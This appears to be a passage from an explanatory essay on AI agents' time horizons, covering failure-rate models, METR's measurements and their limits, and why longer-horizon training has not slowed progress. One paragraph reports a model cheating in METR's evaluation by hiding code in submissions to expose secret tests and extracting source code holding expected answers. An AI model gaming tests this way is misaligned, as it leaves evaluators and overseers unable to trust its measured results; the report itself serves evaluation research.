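Human engineers succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded at twelve hours. Ord writes that the predicted rate at twelve hours is 6%, but his formula gives 0.4%, so the discrepancy is larger than he says. This may be because humans are better at correcting their mistakes. But as Ord noted, pooling engineers of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant failure rate.

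### Do failure rates fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution from the statistics of survival:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall length of task the agent can manage. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. The rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a much better λ but about the same κ.

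Ord accepted the result, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. He and Hamilton both pointed out that the Weibull curve fits no better than METR's. The choice between the two curves matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliability, as the next table shows for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

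| Assumed curve | Task length at 99% success | At 80% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 33 hours |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 74 hours |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon a quarter as long | 6 minutes | 2.5 hours | 90 hours |

All three curves agree at 50% reliability, where there is the most data. Nobody can tell from that data whether such an agent is 99% reliable for half a minute or for nine minutes.

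Hamilton read the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, which would be good evidence for accumulation within a task. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose agents have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and sixteen hours on the rest. They succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate for all tasks, 73% success at one hour would imply only 8% at eight hours. The failure rate in this example is constant on every task, but it seems to fall because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

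Zhao proved that a horizon curve of METR's form or the Weibull form can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however much data there is. Repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. If the early part of a task is the riskiest, the two short runs should be less likely to both succeed, because they go through the risky part twice.

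For the leading models, two successful runs were typically about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. In METR's older data, the results for all five leading models were inconsistent with a falling failure rate. In the newer data, Zhao could test five leading models in the same way, and the results for three of them were also inconsistent with a falling rate. When he used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models gave a clear result.

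Zhao's conclusions depend on assumptions that he says can't be verified from the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and analysis in his preprint. He gives two explanations for the result. The failure rate may rise during a task as errors compound, or human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. The unanimous runs seem to support the second explanation, because compounding errors would cause only some runs of a task to fail.

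To settle the question, researchers need to vary the length of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did so in 10,664 runs on generated tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as the chained-steps rule predicts. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed abruptly. Extrapolating from short tasks would work in most of these cases but fail badly where success drops abruptly. The rate of decline also depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model, so a rate measured on one kind can't safely be applied to another.

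### The newest figures and their limits

By 2026, the leading models had become too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February and Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more in May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few tasks in the suite are that long, so one or two lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate substantially.

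The estimates for ordinary models are more robust. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and remeasured 14 models, the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. But METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve relating human time to difficulty predicted held-out results better than METR's. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but extrapolating it requires assuming that human time and difficulty will keep the same relationship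 on tasks nobody has tried yet.

Cheating has made some results impossible to interpret. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on its standard agent software.

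The longest horizons also don't apply to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam collected figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their employees' use of AI. He calculated that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizons did.

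Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's engineers are usually new to the code they work on, and someone who knows it can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR would rate at two and a half hours might take an OpenAI employee 15 minutes. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and the benchmark figure is an extrapolation.

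METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who reported the results on 20 November, say that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

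That zero is a whole-task score, so it is weak evidence about how far away success is. Models' designs might be improving with every generation but still fall short of what a METR researcher would use, as their work did for years in the 14-requirement reproduction, or they might have no merit at all. If the staff also graded parts of each design, such as whether the question is worth asking and whether the scoring would work, they could compare successive models to see which is true. Ideally, they would also publish a forecast based on those grades and check it against the next model, because nearly all the evidence that partial scores give early warning comes from looking back after a success.

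### Why longer tasks were expected to slow progress

One argument for expecting growth in time horizons to slow is that if tasks take ten times as long, each outcome reward requires about ten times as much computing but carries no more information.

Ajeya Cotra made a version of this argument central to *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, her 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She defined a task's effective horizon length as the amount of experience a model needs, on average, before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Her estimate of the computing needed for training is roughly

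computing per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of samples

All else equal, a skill with an effective horizon of an hour needs 3,600 times as much training as a skill with a horizon of one second.

Combined with METR's trend, the argument implies that progress should slow if developers train on tasks as long as the ones their models can do. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and the compute needed for each reward would grow by the same factor. Training compute has historically grown only three- or fourfold a year, so the number of rewards a developer could obtain would fall by half or more every year.

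No such slowdown has appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, including METR's horizon. Reasoning models, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because WeirdML gives models only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures cover mainly mathematics and programming, where a verifier is easy to build.

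Patel offered a prize for explaining why progress hadn't slowed, and the software engineer Sean Goedecke responded with *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*. He suggests that developers may be getting much more out of the same computing power, largely by fixing mistakes. He cites a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise to give an accurate total. Fixing one such bug might save more computing power than longer tasks consume.

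Goedecke also argues that models can become more capable without becoming more intelligent. He thinks some models failed at the Towers of Hanoi because they predicted that it would take hundreds of moves and did not attempt it. Training on longer tasks may have taught them to keep going, which would help on every long task at once. This explanation fits the accumulation account well, but he calls it a pet theory and offers no experiment.

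Finally, he suggests that progress may have slowed without anybody noticing, since people find it hard to judge models about as clever as they are. That could be true of general impressions, but it doesn't explain METR's results, which are scored automatically. The units of the time horizon are, however, open to Nguyen and Fithian's objections.

Cotra's definition suggests another answer, because effective horizon length is the time until useful feedback arrives, which can be much shorter than the task. With a curriculum of shorter tasks or rewards for individual steps, the model can learn without completing a long attempt each time. On the accumulation account, tasks can therefore get longer without a matching rise in training compute, whereas blind trial and error on whole tasks should need steadily more compute as tasks lengthen. To that extent, the missing slowdown favours accumulation.

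Recent acceleration in AI progress is only weak evidence about which account is right, because developers have also been spending more. Reinforcement learning initially took up a small share of training budgets, so for a while developers could expand it much faster than their total computing. AI systems also now do some of the research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted research. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

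Under either explanation, the computing needed per reward could be rising unnoticed. If so, progress would slow only when budgets stop growing so quickly, and a forecast based on the trend so far would miss the slowdown. Developers could test this by publishing how much computing a given improvement takes on tasks of different lengths. Goedecke doubts that even they have a good estimate of how much of the computing in a training run is useful.
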